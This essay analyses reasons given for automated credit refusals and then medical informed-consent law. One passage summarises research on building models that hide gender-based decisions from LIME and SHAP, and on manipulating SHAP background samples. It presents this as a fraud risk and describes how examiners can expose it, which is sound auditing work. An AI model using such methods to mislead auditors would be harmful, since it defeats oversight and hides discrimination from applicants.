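*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the nonprofit research organization FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, is one of the most thorough tests of these tools in lending. The team built default-prediction models of varying complexity and examined tools from seven technology companies and open-source methods. For adverse-action notices, it assessed fidelity (whether a tool identified factors that drove the model's prediction), consistency across tools and models, and usability.

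The results were mixed. Some tools reliably identified important factors even in complex models, which counts against the view that nobody can extract accurate reasons from such models. Others did worse, and different tools often named different factors for the same applicant. No tool was best for every model and purpose. A lender therefore cannot meet the accuracy requirement just by buying explanation software, and has to test that software on its own model.

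Tests of whether a stated reason is the real one are hard to design. The usual approach is to change the factors that a tool has named and see whether the prediction changes. But if either of two factors is enough to produce the decision, a tester who changes one at a time will see no effect and wrongly mark both reasons as false. Changing both together gives the right answer, but the tester has to know to do that.

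Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues (2022) studied conflicts between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had met the problem in their own work. They then ran six attribution methods on four datasets, including a well-known set of German loan records, and measured whether the methods chose the same top factors, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each factor helped or hurt. The methods often disagreed. The data scientists had no principled way to choose between them, and many relied on habit or personal preference.

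Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. The two baselines for a points scorecard also produce different rankings, and the CFPB accepts both. Some of the six methods measure different things. But the law requires lenders to give *the* principal reasons, and if three respectable methods yield three different lists, a lender can choose the list it prefers. It might choose the one that is easiest to defend or looks least like discrimination, and each letter it sent would have a technical justification.

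### Hiding a factor on purpose

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues built blatantly discriminatory models that kept both tools from detecting the bias. One model, which used a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, made its decisions on gender alone.

The attack exploits how LIME and the tested version of SHAP work. Both query a model about altered applicants, many of whom look unlike anyone in the real data. The researchers trained a detector to tell real applicants from altered ones. The model decided by gender when the detector judged an applicant real, and by a harmless factor, loan payments relative to income, when it judged the applicant altered. Most of the tools' queries therefore triggered the harmless rule, and their explanations reported that rule. SHAP resisted the attack more often than LIME, but not reliably.

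*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji, Hara and colleagues, 2022) later showed that a dishonest company can manipulate SHAP explanations without tampering with the model. SHAP compares each person with a background sample. The company can choose a sample that makes a sensitive factor such as sex appear less important but is similar enough to the full data to pass a statistical check.

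These are laboratory demonstrations, and neither paper found a lender doing this. A lender that did would be committing deliberate fraud that its engineers could testify about, and many would think the risk too great. The more realistic worry is that neither an applicant nor a regulator can discover the trick from the letters alone. An examiner with access to the model can run real applicants through it, change only their recorded sex and see whether the decisions change. That would expose the German loan model at once, because its detector would still classify the altered applicants as real.

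### Models that need no separate explanation

All of these difficulties arise because the lender decides with one procedure and explains with another. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that the explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model that made the decision. If it always matched that model, the two would be equivalent and the lender wouldn't need both. If the explanation is wrong for 10 percent of applicants, they can't tell whether they are in that group.

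She proposes using only models that people can read directly, such as short scorecards or sums of simple curves, one for each factor. Such a model can be quite complex and still show exactly what each factor contributed.

Rudin's group at Duke had tried this on credit data. In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a public contest that gave teams about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines and required them to build an opaque model and then explain it. The group submitted an interpretable model instead. Rudin and Radin reported in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that this model was about as accurate as the best opaque models for the data.

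Lenders reply that accuracy is worth a great deal to them and to borrowers. If a lender has a million loans of $10,000 and loses 60 percent of the balance on each default, a better model that cuts the default rate from 4 percent to 3.8 percent would prevent 2,000 defaults and save $12 million. The lender could also use the better predictions to approve people whom a cruder model would have refused. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) found that machine learning predicted default on US mortgages better than the traditional statistical model, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the change.

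That evidence does not fully answer Rudin's argument, because the comparison is with the traditional model, not the best interpretable one. The contest is not decisive either, because it used a tidy file with 23 factors, and an interpretable model might fall further behind on thousands of raw bank transactions. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) made the most careful case for the lenders' side in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They conclude that a rule allowing only fully transparent models gives up useful predictions, and that a regulator usually does better to permit complex models and require explanations aimed at the particular harm it fears. This works only if the lender cannot game the explanation, and the Slack and Laberge experiments cast doubt on that.

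For ordinary credit files, Rudin seems to have the stronger argument. It would be fair to ask a lender that wants to use an opaque model to show, on its own data, how much accuracy it would lose with an interpretable one. Regulation B does not require this. It holds every lender to the same standard of accuracy and lets each choose its own model.

Even with an interpretable model, which shows each factor's contribution, the lender must choose a baseline to say which contributions were the principal ones, and the applicant with two sufficient causes would still have two.

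### A lender accused of sending inaccurate reasons

On July 10, 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations. The state's main allegation was that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting models would harm non-White and non-citizen consumers, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that the models helped determine eligibility, loan terms and price. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage process, in use since 2014, that included "knockout rules," under which a single fact ended an application.

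According to the National Law Review, the state also alleged that Earnest's denial notices failed to explain the real basis for its decisions because of limits in the design of its system. Earnest's underwriters could also allegedly override the models without any written policy, which led to inconsistent results for similar applicants.

A knockout rule refuses an applicant automatically because of a single fact, so nobody needs Shapley values to explain the refusal. But the lender can lose that reason before the letter goes out, for instance if the program that prints letters has no entry for the rule. Overrides create a similar gap, because the reason exists only in the underwriter's head unless she has to write it down. These failures are more mundane than the ones researchers study, and a lender could send false reasons for both kinds of refusal even with an excellent attribution method.

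The case was settled through an Assurance of Discontinuance, which stands in place of a court order, so no judge ruled on whether the notices were inaccurate. Metrey's *No AI Law?* (2025) traced the allegations to the state's law on unfair and deceptive practices and to federal fair-lending law, neither of which was written for AI. The settlement came two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars on the subject, which shows that a state can pursue inaccurate notices without them. Besides improving its notices, Earnest had to adopt governance procedures for its AI, test its lending for fairness every year, stop using certain variables and report to the Attorney General.

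### What the Federal Reserve's governors have said

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave a speech on AI in finance in Milan on November 16, 2026, his fourth entirely about AI in a year. *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026) focuses on trading, cyberattacks and bank runs, and discusses lending more briefly. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable." He also called for reducing the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending.

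Replicability deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of credit notices. LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so two runs on the same applicant can rank factors of similar importance differently. A lender that does not fix the sampling in advance could get two different sets of principal reasons for the same decision, and it would have trouble telling a court which set was accurate.

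Barr also said that AI could improve access to financial services, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). His colleague Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top bank regulator, had emphasized such benefits more in July. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman* her view that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use it. The two statements don't conflict, but Bowman's position leaves more of the checking of explanations to the banks.

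PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. The accuracy requirement offers little protection against this. If a model refuses an applicant because of gaps in her employment, "irregular employment" is an accurate reason, even if such gaps closely track race or sex among the lender's applicants. The accuracy requirement doesn't make the lender disclose what a factor stands in for.

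## Whether a reason tells people what they can change

A reason for refusing credit can be specific and accurate and still be useless as advice. The applicant on the five-factor scorecard has 130 points and needs 150. Suppose paying down her cards would earn her 22 points, enough to get the loan, while each additional year of credit history would earn her 5, so she would need four years to pass by waiting. A lender that compares her with all applicants lists length of history first. The letter is lawful because that is the factor on which she falls furthest behind.

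A lender that compares the applicant with people who barely passed would list card utilization first. This is good advice only by luck, because that method also measures how far she lags without considering how much she can change. Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the factors that hurt her most, but not what would reverse the decision.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in a person's circumstances that would have led to a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They wanted companies to be able to explain automated decisions without revealing how their models work, an idea that the EU's Court of Justice has since taken up. They also wanted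 people to understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. The loan applicant learns that her income was too low, can object if she really earns £46,000, and otherwise knows what income to aim for.

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's facts that the model would approve. If *x* is her present file and *x*′ the changed one, the usual measure of the distance between them is

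*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*′(*k*) − *x*(*k*)| / MAD(*k*)

where the sum runs over all factors *k*. MAD(*k*), the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between applicants' values for that factor and the median value. Dividing by it puts pounds of income and years of employment on one scale.

That scale comes from the lender's data and may have little to do with the applicant's life. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a hypothetical lender whose data equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and a competitor whose data equate it with $10,000. Suppose an applicant could get approval from either with $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender would tell her to stay in her job another year, because it counts $8,000 as 1.6 years, while the competitor would tell her to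 earn more, because it counts $8,000 as 0.8 years.

The nearest change may also be impossible for the applicant to make. For example, "Had you been ten years older, we would have approved you" can be a valid counterfactual. Researchers therefore use a narrower notion, recourse, which is a feasible change that would lead to approval.

Even good advice can become outdated when lenders retrain their models. An applicant who spends a year paying down her cards may find that the pass mark is now 155. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a company could agree by contract to give the better outcome to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Without such a promise, a counterfactual applies only to the model used to reject her application.

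### Factors are not actions

Barocas and colleagues argue that both counterfactuals and principal reasons rest on assumptions that few people notice. One is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant can increase her income only through steps such as finding a better job, waiting for a raise or working more hours, and a new job would also reset her length of employment.

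Paying down her credit cards leaves the applicant only two points above the scorecard's pass mark. If she changes jobs to earn the money and loses more than two of her 20 points for job tenure, the lender will refuse her again. She therefore also needed to know what not to change, but a letter with three reasons would not have listed job tenure under either lawful method, because she matches or beats the average on it.

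A lender rarely knows enough about an applicant to advise her well. The easiest change for her depends on her health, family and plans, and a lender that collected all this to improve its letters would seriously invade her privacy. The lender also has its own interests. Barocas and colleagues note that it could tell an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan without mentioning what would earn her a lower rate. They would require lenders to disclose how they choose explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the one lawyers owe clients.

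Their most important objection to counterfactuals is that they can hide discrimination. If a model depends heavily on something an applicant cannot change, such as race, an explanation that lists only easy changes will hide this, and the applicant may believe that her debts were the problem. Since Congress wanted lenders to give reasons mainly to discourage discrimination, advice should not replace the principal reasons, though a letter can include both under separate headings.

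### How often the stated reasons are any use

Cheon, Wernerfelt, Friedler and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often common explanation methods point to a factor that an applicant could change to win approval. They scored each factor by finding the values the applicant could feasibly change it to, running the model on each, and recording the share that win approval. In their example, a model rejects a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or to none would win approval, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans has a responsiveness score of two-thirds. Adding a guarantor has a score of 1, and age has a score of 0 because she can't change it.

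The researchers trained models on three public lending datasets, including home equity data from FICO's contest. They explained each refusal with the four factors that SHAP or LIME ranked highest, to match the CFPB's suggested limit. These are the results for a logistic regression, a traditional kind of scoring model, as percentages of the people it refused.

| | Home equity | German loans | Give Me Some Credit |
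|---|---|---|---|
| No feasible change wins approval | 22.2 | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| Changing one factor is enough | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Two or more factors must change | 36.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| None of SHAP's four reasons works alone | 77.3 | 100.0 | 46.8 |
| None of LIME's four reasons works alone | 92.7 | 91.7 | 65.5 |

The last two rows look worse than they are because a reason fails this test if changing that factor alone would not win approval, even if changing it along with another factor would. In the home equity data, even a perfect method could have named a factor that was enough by itself for only 41 percent of those refused. SHAP did so for 22.7 percent, a little over half of the people it could have helped. The strictness of the test explains less of the German result, because three-quarters of those refused could have won approval by changing one factor, and SHAP's four reasons never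 included it.

A lender might leave out factors that nobody can change, such as age. With SHAP, this cut the failure rate from 77.3 to 70.3 percent in the home equity data and from 100 to 65.1 percent in the German data. But many of the remaining factors are ones that a particular applicant could change and still be denied the loan.

The figures for people with no recourse are probably too low, because the researchers ruled out only changes that nobody could make. They counted a very large raise as feasible, for example. They also built the models they tested, and a lender's model might leave fewer or more people without recourse.

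Even a reason that an applicant could act on may not help unless it says which way to change the factor and by how much, and Regulation B lets lenders omit both. In a further test with a more complex model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99 percent of her available credit who would be approved if she cut this to 66 percent, denied at 55 percent, and approved again below about 50 percent. For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would win approval was a drop of at least $581. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn, or be allowed to learn, to reward lower income. A lender can prevent such results by requiring that higher income never count against an applicant, so the example is mainly a warning to lenders that don't.

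The researchers propose listing the factors with the highest responsiveness scores. If a person has no recourse, they would withhold the explanation and alert developers or regulators. American lenders could not lawfully withhold it, because everyone they refuse is entitled to the principal reasons. An applicant who can do nothing about the reasons for her refusal may also have the most cause to ask whether the model is fair.

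Alerting the developer is a better idea, and a lender could do it before the model refuses anyone. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) extended responsiveness scoring to changes in several factors at once by testing a random sample of the feasible changes. If 29 sampled changes all fail, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in ten feasible changes would work. They applied the method to a model that predicted whether people released from prison in New York would be rearrested. For 17.3 percent of those predicted to be rearrested, the prediction was effectively fixed, even if they could have cleared their criminal history. The model relied on their age at release and history of drug abuse.

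### When fixing one reason is not enough

An applicant with both high credit utilization and a recent default may have to fix both. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem in rules for public benefits and computer access. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either one disqualifies the family. A language model explains the refusal by citing the assets. The explanation is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it because of the home.

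A sufficient reason is a set of facts that is enough for a refusal but would not be if any one of them were removed. An explanation offers recourse only if it includes at least one changeable fact from every sufficient reason. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V tested, a single correct reason almost never offered recourse when a refusal had several sufficient reasons.

He then had 20 language models explain refusals that had more than one cause. The strongest commercial models mentioned enough facts in 92 to 99 percent of cases and small open models in 23 to 70 percent, but even the strongest averaged only 84 percent when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking other models whether the stated reasons were correct barely helped identify the bad explanations. Asking them whether acting on the explanation would work helped far more, at least when the judge was a strong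 model. A lender that checks its letters only for accuracy would probably also miss the ones that leave out necessary reasons.

Lenders with knockout rules face this problem too, and the accuracy requirement can make it worse. If a lender's system stops at the first disqualifying fact, an accurate letter cites only that fact. An applicant could clear up a default, apply again and learn about the utilization rule only when refused again. To prevent this, the lender would have to run every check before writing the letter, which Regulation B does not require.

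### What applicants do with the letters

All this matters less if applicants ignore their letters, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do. Even the randomized experiment in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), with 400 participants in France, used a hypothetical refusal. It could therefore measure how people react to an explanation but not whether they later pay down a credit card.

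The most direct figures come from a consumer survey, U.S. News & World Report's *When Denied a Credit Card, a Third Point to Low Credit Scores* (2023). About 44 percent of people who had been denied a card said they read the notice. Asked what they did next, 53 percent said they did nothing, 32.5 percent said they applied for a different card, and 13.2 percent said they called the issuer to ask it to reconsider. These numbers are rough because the article gives no sample size and people may misremember what they read.

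The most common reason respondents gave for being refused credit was a low credit score (31.2 percent), which Regulation B does not accept as a reason. Some issuers may have broken the rule, but respondents may also have been remembering the score in their FCRA notice, since a three-digit number is easier to remember than a phrase such as "proportion of balances to credit limits."

Freddie Mac (2022), which buys mortgages from lenders, surveyed 1,531 people whose mortgage applications had failed in the previous four years. Those who later got a mortgage were more likely than the rest to report a problem they could fix quickly, such as missing documents, and less likely to report low credit scores, bad credit histories or trouble with the down payment. This fits the idea that reasons people can act on help them, but doesn't prove it, because someone who lacked only a document was already close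 to approval. The notice may also have added little to what the loan officer told applicants.

The letters also don't reach the many people who want credit but never apply for it. According to the economist Ladeira, 13 to 18 percent of US households in 2019 did not apply for a loan because they expected a refusal, while lenders rejected 11 to 23 percent.

### Correcting errors

Correcting a mistake is the clearest use for a notice, since the applicant doesn't have to change anything about her life. The Federal Trade Commission told the Senate Commerce Committee in testimony that a notice based on a credit report must tell the consumer that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

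In the FTC's 2012 study, researchers helped 1,001 people review 2,968 of their credit reports and encouraged them to dispute errors that could affect their credit. One in four found such an error, and one in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute. The corrections changed the scores of slightly more than one in ten participants, and about one in 20 saw a change of more than 25 points. The scorecard applicant was 20 points short, though her lender's points are not on the same scale.

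The FTC concluded that 5 percent of consumers had errors on at least one credit report that could make them pay more for credit or insurance. Slides in the Utah Legislature's records show that the credit industry preferred another figure from the same study, that 97.8 percent of reports had no such errors. Both figures can be true because each person has three reports, and an error may appear on only one. A lender may use any of the three.

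These participants had help that people with a refusal letter don't get. PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, a release from the credit bureau industry, cites a CFPB finding that only 1.3 to 3.9 percent of consumers filed disputes. Because one in four participants found a potentially harmful error with help, the low dispute rate suggests that most errors go unchallenged, though the industry presents it as a sign of accuracy.

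### Whether information changes behavior

The best experiment on borrowers tested emails about credit scores, not reasons for refusal. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) studied more than 400,000 student loan borrowers in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* Some received quarterly emails saying they could see their score on the website of their lender, Sallie Mae. Those borrowers made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the emails contained no personal information, so borrowers had to log in to see their scores.

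This is good evidence that information about credit can change what people do. It is weaker evidence for refusal letters, which arrive once, after bad news, and often concern debts that the applicant can't easily repay. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* describes an experiment with overdue digital loans in sub-Saharan Africa. Telling borrowers they could borrow again if they repaid had no effect on average, but offering them a repayment plan raised the share who paid anything from 16 to 25 percent. For many of them, having a manageable way to repay apparently mattered more than having a reason to do so.

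People can also take credit advice too seriously. In Britain, the Centre for Responsible Credit found that frequent messages about scores may lead some people to put credit repayments ahead of household bills. Barocas and colleagues had already warned that a step that improves someone's credit can make other parts of their life worse.

### The gaming objection

If lenders tell people what to change, some will improve their scores without becoming any more likely to repay. For example, an applicant can lower her card utilization by repaying debt, but she can also do it by getting a higher credit limit while owing as much as before. In the same article as its survey, U.S. News & World Report recommends asking for a higher limit.

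A lender could prevent gaming by using only factors that people can't change, but this can make its model much less accurate. Cheon and colleagues tested this approach in 2025 on models that detect automated Twitter accounts. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random automated account as more suspicious than a random human one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. The best unrestricted model scored 76.3 percent, but accounts could game 60 percent of its predictions. With only unchangeable factors, accuracy fell to 57 percent. The researchers then tested 901 models for gaming and chose the most accurate of the 76 that passed. It scored 72.7 percent, and accounts could game about 10 percent of its predictions.

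A lending model that used only factors people can't change would also leave everyone it refused with no way to get approved. Lenders should choose factors that applicants can't easily improve without becoming a better risk. Paying bills on time is a good factor by this standard, unlike credit limits.

Much of what lenders might call gaming is behavior they want. Liao, Martin, Wang and colleagues warned borrowers about credit reporting in two field experiments (*What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*). The warnings cut default rates by 3.7 to 7 percentage points. The effect was similar whether borrowers were warned before or after taking the loan, which suggests that the warnings made people repay more rather than just deterring risky borrowers. The warnings revealed less than a list of scoring factors would, but the results show that borrowers who know what lenders are watching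 may respond by repaying.

The objection is weak against naming a factor, since any newspaper can tell readers that utilization matters. It is stronger against exact thresholds, and strongest against interactive tools that let people test many changes, because enough answers would allow someone to reconstruct the model. Arunkumar V distinguishes decisions by subject, because full reasons for refusing access to a computer system can help an attacker, while partial reasons for refusing benefits can lead a family to waste months of effort. Credit seems closer to benefits, because the lender knows who is applying and can check the applicant's debts and payment record with a credit bureau before lending.

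## What a doctor must tell a patient

A lender chooses its reasons from the facts it used in its decision, but a doctor describing an operation has no such limited list. Almost any surgery can go wrong in dozens of ways, most of them very unlikely. Courts need a test for which of these risks the doctor must mention, and they have used three.

Under the professional test, which the Kansas court used in Irma Natanson's case, a doctor need only tell patients what doctors customarily tell them. The British version, from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), protects a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors do something different. Under the reasonable-patient test, a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think significant. The particular-patient test adds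 any risk that the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to this patient. If a woman has told her surgeon that she would rather keep her pain than risk a visible scar, he must warn her about scarring, even if most people in her position would not care.

### From the doctor's view to the patient's

The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected the professional test in Jerry Canterbury's case. It doubted that doctors had much of a custom to follow. It was concerned that a court could mistake the absence of a custom for a custom of saying nothing, and that medical witnesses might only be describing what they would have done themselves. The court adopted the reasonable-patient test instead. It conceded that patients would be best served if doctors had to disclose whatever each patient personally thought significant, but it considered this unfair to doctors, who would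 have to guess. The court also did not require doctors to list every danger. They need not mention those that everyone knows about, such as infection, or those the patient has already discovered.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the question in *Sidaway* (1985). An operation to relieve pain in her neck, shoulder and arm had left Mrs. Sidaway severely disabled. The operation carried a 1 to 2 percent risk of damage to the spinal column and nerve roots. She lost, and would probably have lost under any test, because she had no reliable evidence that her surgeon had failed to warn her, as the High Court of Australia noted in *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992).

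The judges in *Sidaway* disagreed about the law. Lord Diplock applied *Bolam* in full. He thought mentioning a risk could only deter patients from treatment they needed, and that a highly educated man who wanted to know the risks would ask. Lord Scarman wanted the reasonable-patient test. Lord Bridge took a middle position. Medical opinion would usually decide what a doctor had to disclose, but a judge could overrule it if disclosing a risk was so obviously necessary to an informed choice that no prudent doctor would fail to do so. His example was a 10 percent risk of a stroke. He also thought a doctor must answer a patient's specific questions truthfully.

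That last rule is hard to reconcile with the professional test. If medical opinion determines what a doctor should disclose, a patient's question shouldn't change that duty, since it doesn't change medical opinion. The Australian judges made this point in *Rogers*, where the patient had asked many questions.

Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. Nearly 40 years later, a surgeon, Christopher Rogers, told her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore some of its sight. He did not mention sympathetic ophthalmia, a condition in which surgery on one eye causes inflammation in the other. She developed it after the operation, lost the sight in her good eye and was left almost totally blind.

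According to the trial judge, Whitaker had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about possible complications. The day before surgery, she asked whether her good eye could be covered to protect it. But she never asked whether operating on the right eye could harm the left, and some doctors testified that only this exact question would have called for a warning. The High Court of Australia found that view "curious." It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor could tell that this particular patient would be likely to. Whitaker kept her award of about A$808,000. Under *Bolam*, Rogers would probably have won, since reputable doctors testified that they would not have warned Whitaker either.

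The UK Supreme Court adopted the Australian test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and in 9 to 10 percent of their vaginal births the baby's shoulders get stuck, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention dystocia. She testified that if she mentioned it to patients, "most women" would ask for a cesarean, which she thought was not in their interests.

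McLellan's threshold for offering Montgomery a cesarean was an expected birth weight of 4 kilograms, and she had estimated 3.9. She later accepted that she had used the wrong date and that the estimate should have been over 4. Montgomery could not have caught this mistake, just as a rejected applicant cannot check a lender's pass mark. Her son's shoulders got stuck during the birth, and he was deprived of oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to deliver him. He has cerebral palsy and a paralyzed arm.

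The Scottish courts had ruled against Montgomery partly because she had expressed general worries but hadn't asked about specific risks. The UK Supreme Court disagreed because, as Judge Robinson had said in *Canterbury*, uninformed patients don't know what to ask. It also rejected the *Bolam* test for advice about risks, because doctors who disagree about what to tell patients often disagree about how far to respect a patient's right to choose, and medical training doesn't settle that question.

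### Why a rare risk can be material

The four cases show how poorly probability alone predicts whether a doctor had to speak.

| Case | Undisclosed risk | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Canterbury* (1972) | Paralysis | About 1% | New trial, for a jury to decide |
| *Sidaway* (1985) | Damage to spinal column and nerve roots | 1–2% | Patient lost |
| *Rogers* (1992) | Inflammation of the good eye | About 1 in 14,000 | Patient won |
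| *Montgomery* (2015) | Shoulder dystocia | 9–10% | Patient won |

The risk in *Montgomery* was more than 1,000 times as likely as the one in *Rogers*. The chance of sympathetic ophthalmia was 1 in 14,000, or slightly higher after an earlier injury like Whitaker's, and the chance of blindness was lower still because the condition doesn't always destroy sight. But it was the only complication that could blind her in both eyes, and Rogers himself agreed that it was the worst possible outcome for her apart from death under anesthetic. More common complications, such as a detached retina, threatened only an eye that she could barely use. The surgery was also optional, and she had made it clear that she feared for her good eye.

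The UK Supreme Court said that whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages." Besides the likelihood of harm, it depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the treatment could benefit her, and what the alternatives are and how risky they would be. In Montgomery's case the alternative was much safer, since a planned cesarean carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for the baby.

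The contrast between the two cases depends partly on which event the court counted. The Scottish judges focused on grave injury to the baby, which they considered a tiny risk. The Supreme Court focused on dystocia itself, because it is a frightening emergency that can seriously injure the mother even if the baby is unharmed. The judgment puts the risk of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord at less than 0.1 percent. If that is a share of dystocia cases, as the passage seems to mean, then before labor began, the chance of either outcome for a diabetic woman's baby was below 1 in 10,000, which is not far from the odds in *Rogers*. A test based on probability would be easy to manipulate, because a doctor could make most risks look small by describing only their worst result.

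The court acknowledged several objections to its test: some patients would rather trust their doctor, consultations are short, doctors may become defensive, and nobody can be sure in advance what a judge will consider material. It answered that patients may decline the information and that professional guidance had long set much the same standard. It accepted that the law would become less predictable, but considered this justified to protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid.

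### Who chooses the alternatives

*Montgomery* also required doctors to tell patients about "any reasonable alternative" treatments, without saying who decides what is reasonable. The UK Supreme Court answered that question in *McCulloch and others (Appellants) v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2023). Mr. McCulloch, aged 39, had gone into the hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist, Dr. Labinjoh, considered inflammation around the heart but had no clear diagnosis. When she saw him on April 3, 2012, he said he had no pain, and she saw no reason to prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen and did not mention it as an option. He went home three days later and died of a cardiac arrest the next day.

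His family argued that he should have had the chance to choose the drug. According to Tan (2024), in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*, the family's expert said that doctors usually prescribed it even to patients without pain, to reduce the fluid around the heart, while the health board's expert saw no benefit in it except pain relief.

The court ruled unanimously for the health board. Its reasoning, reported in the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2024), includes the example of a patient with ten possible treatments. The doctor thinks only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. She must tell the patient about all four, including those she does not recommend, and explain their material risks. She need not mention the other six. *Bolam* therefore governs which treatments the doctor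 must discuss, and *Montgomery* governs what she must say about them.

The judges worried that any other rule would make doctors present treatments they considered inappropriate, overwhelm patients with information and leave doctors unsure what a court would later consider reasonable. They took an example from an earlier Scottish case, of a patient for whom the usual treatment would be dangerous because of another condition. But a doctor could explain that danger in a sentence, and no responsible colleague would disagree with her. The ruling is harder to defend where responsible doctors are divided, as they were about McCulloch's treatment. The court held that a doctor may leave out a treatment even if she knows that a responsible body of colleagues considers it reasonable, provided that another responsible body agrees with her.

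The obvious objection is that a patient can't choose a treatment he has never heard of, so the profession can decide for him by shortening the list of treatments he is told about. Heywood and Miola (2025) argue in *Back to the future* that the court wrongly treated the disclosure of alternatives as purely a matter of medical expertise and so diluted *Montgomery*. *Disappointingly clinical*, another commentary on the case, calls the decision inconsistent with *Montgomery* and warns that it could undo much of that ruling's progress. The text of *Montgomery* partly supports the critics. One passage mentions risks and alternative treatments together, and denies that the decision to discuss either is purely a professional one. The *Montgomery* court also tolerated the kind of unpredictability that the later court wanted to avoid.

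Tan considers the ruling defensible but notes that it ignored Singapore's highest court, which had read the same words in *Montgomery* to mean alternatives the patient would want to know about. British judges can still reject a medical opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis. The British court expected this to happen only rarely, and Heywood and Miola doubt that this power will do much to stop doctors from limiting patients' choices.

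### When a doctor may say less

All of these tests have exceptions. In an emergency, a doctor may treat a patient who is unconscious or otherwise unable to consent if waiting would be more dangerous than the treatment. Under *Canterbury*, the doctor should still try to get a relative's consent if there is time.

A patient may also choose not to be told, which the UK Supreme Court compared to ignoring the leaflet that comes with a medicine. The doctor has to judge whether the patient really doesn't want to know. That judgment takes no medical expertise, so the doctor can't defend it by pointing to what colleagues would have done.

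The most contested exception is therapeutic privilege, which lets a doctor withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, as it might if the patient became too distressed to decide rationally. This exception could easily defeat the rule, since any doctor who fears that a patient will refuse treatment can say that refusing would be bad for her. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected that argument and made the doctor prove that the privilege applied. Dr. Spence had testified that knowing about the risk of paralysis could cause harmful psychological reactions, but no evidence showed that Canterbury was emotionally fragile, and Spence hadn't told Canterbury's mother about the risk either. The British court likewise held that McLellan's policy of silence fell outside the exception. In *Rogers*, one judge, Mary Gaudron, would have limited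 the privilege to emergencies and to patients who could not take in or properly weigh the information.

### Why poor disclosure is hard to sue over

Under *Canterbury*, as in most negligence cases, a patient can recover damages for a doctor's silence only if it caused an injury. If surgeons fail to mention a 1 percent risk of paralysis to 1,000 patients, about ten will be paralyzed. The other 990 or so will have no claim over the omission, though they were equally uninformed.

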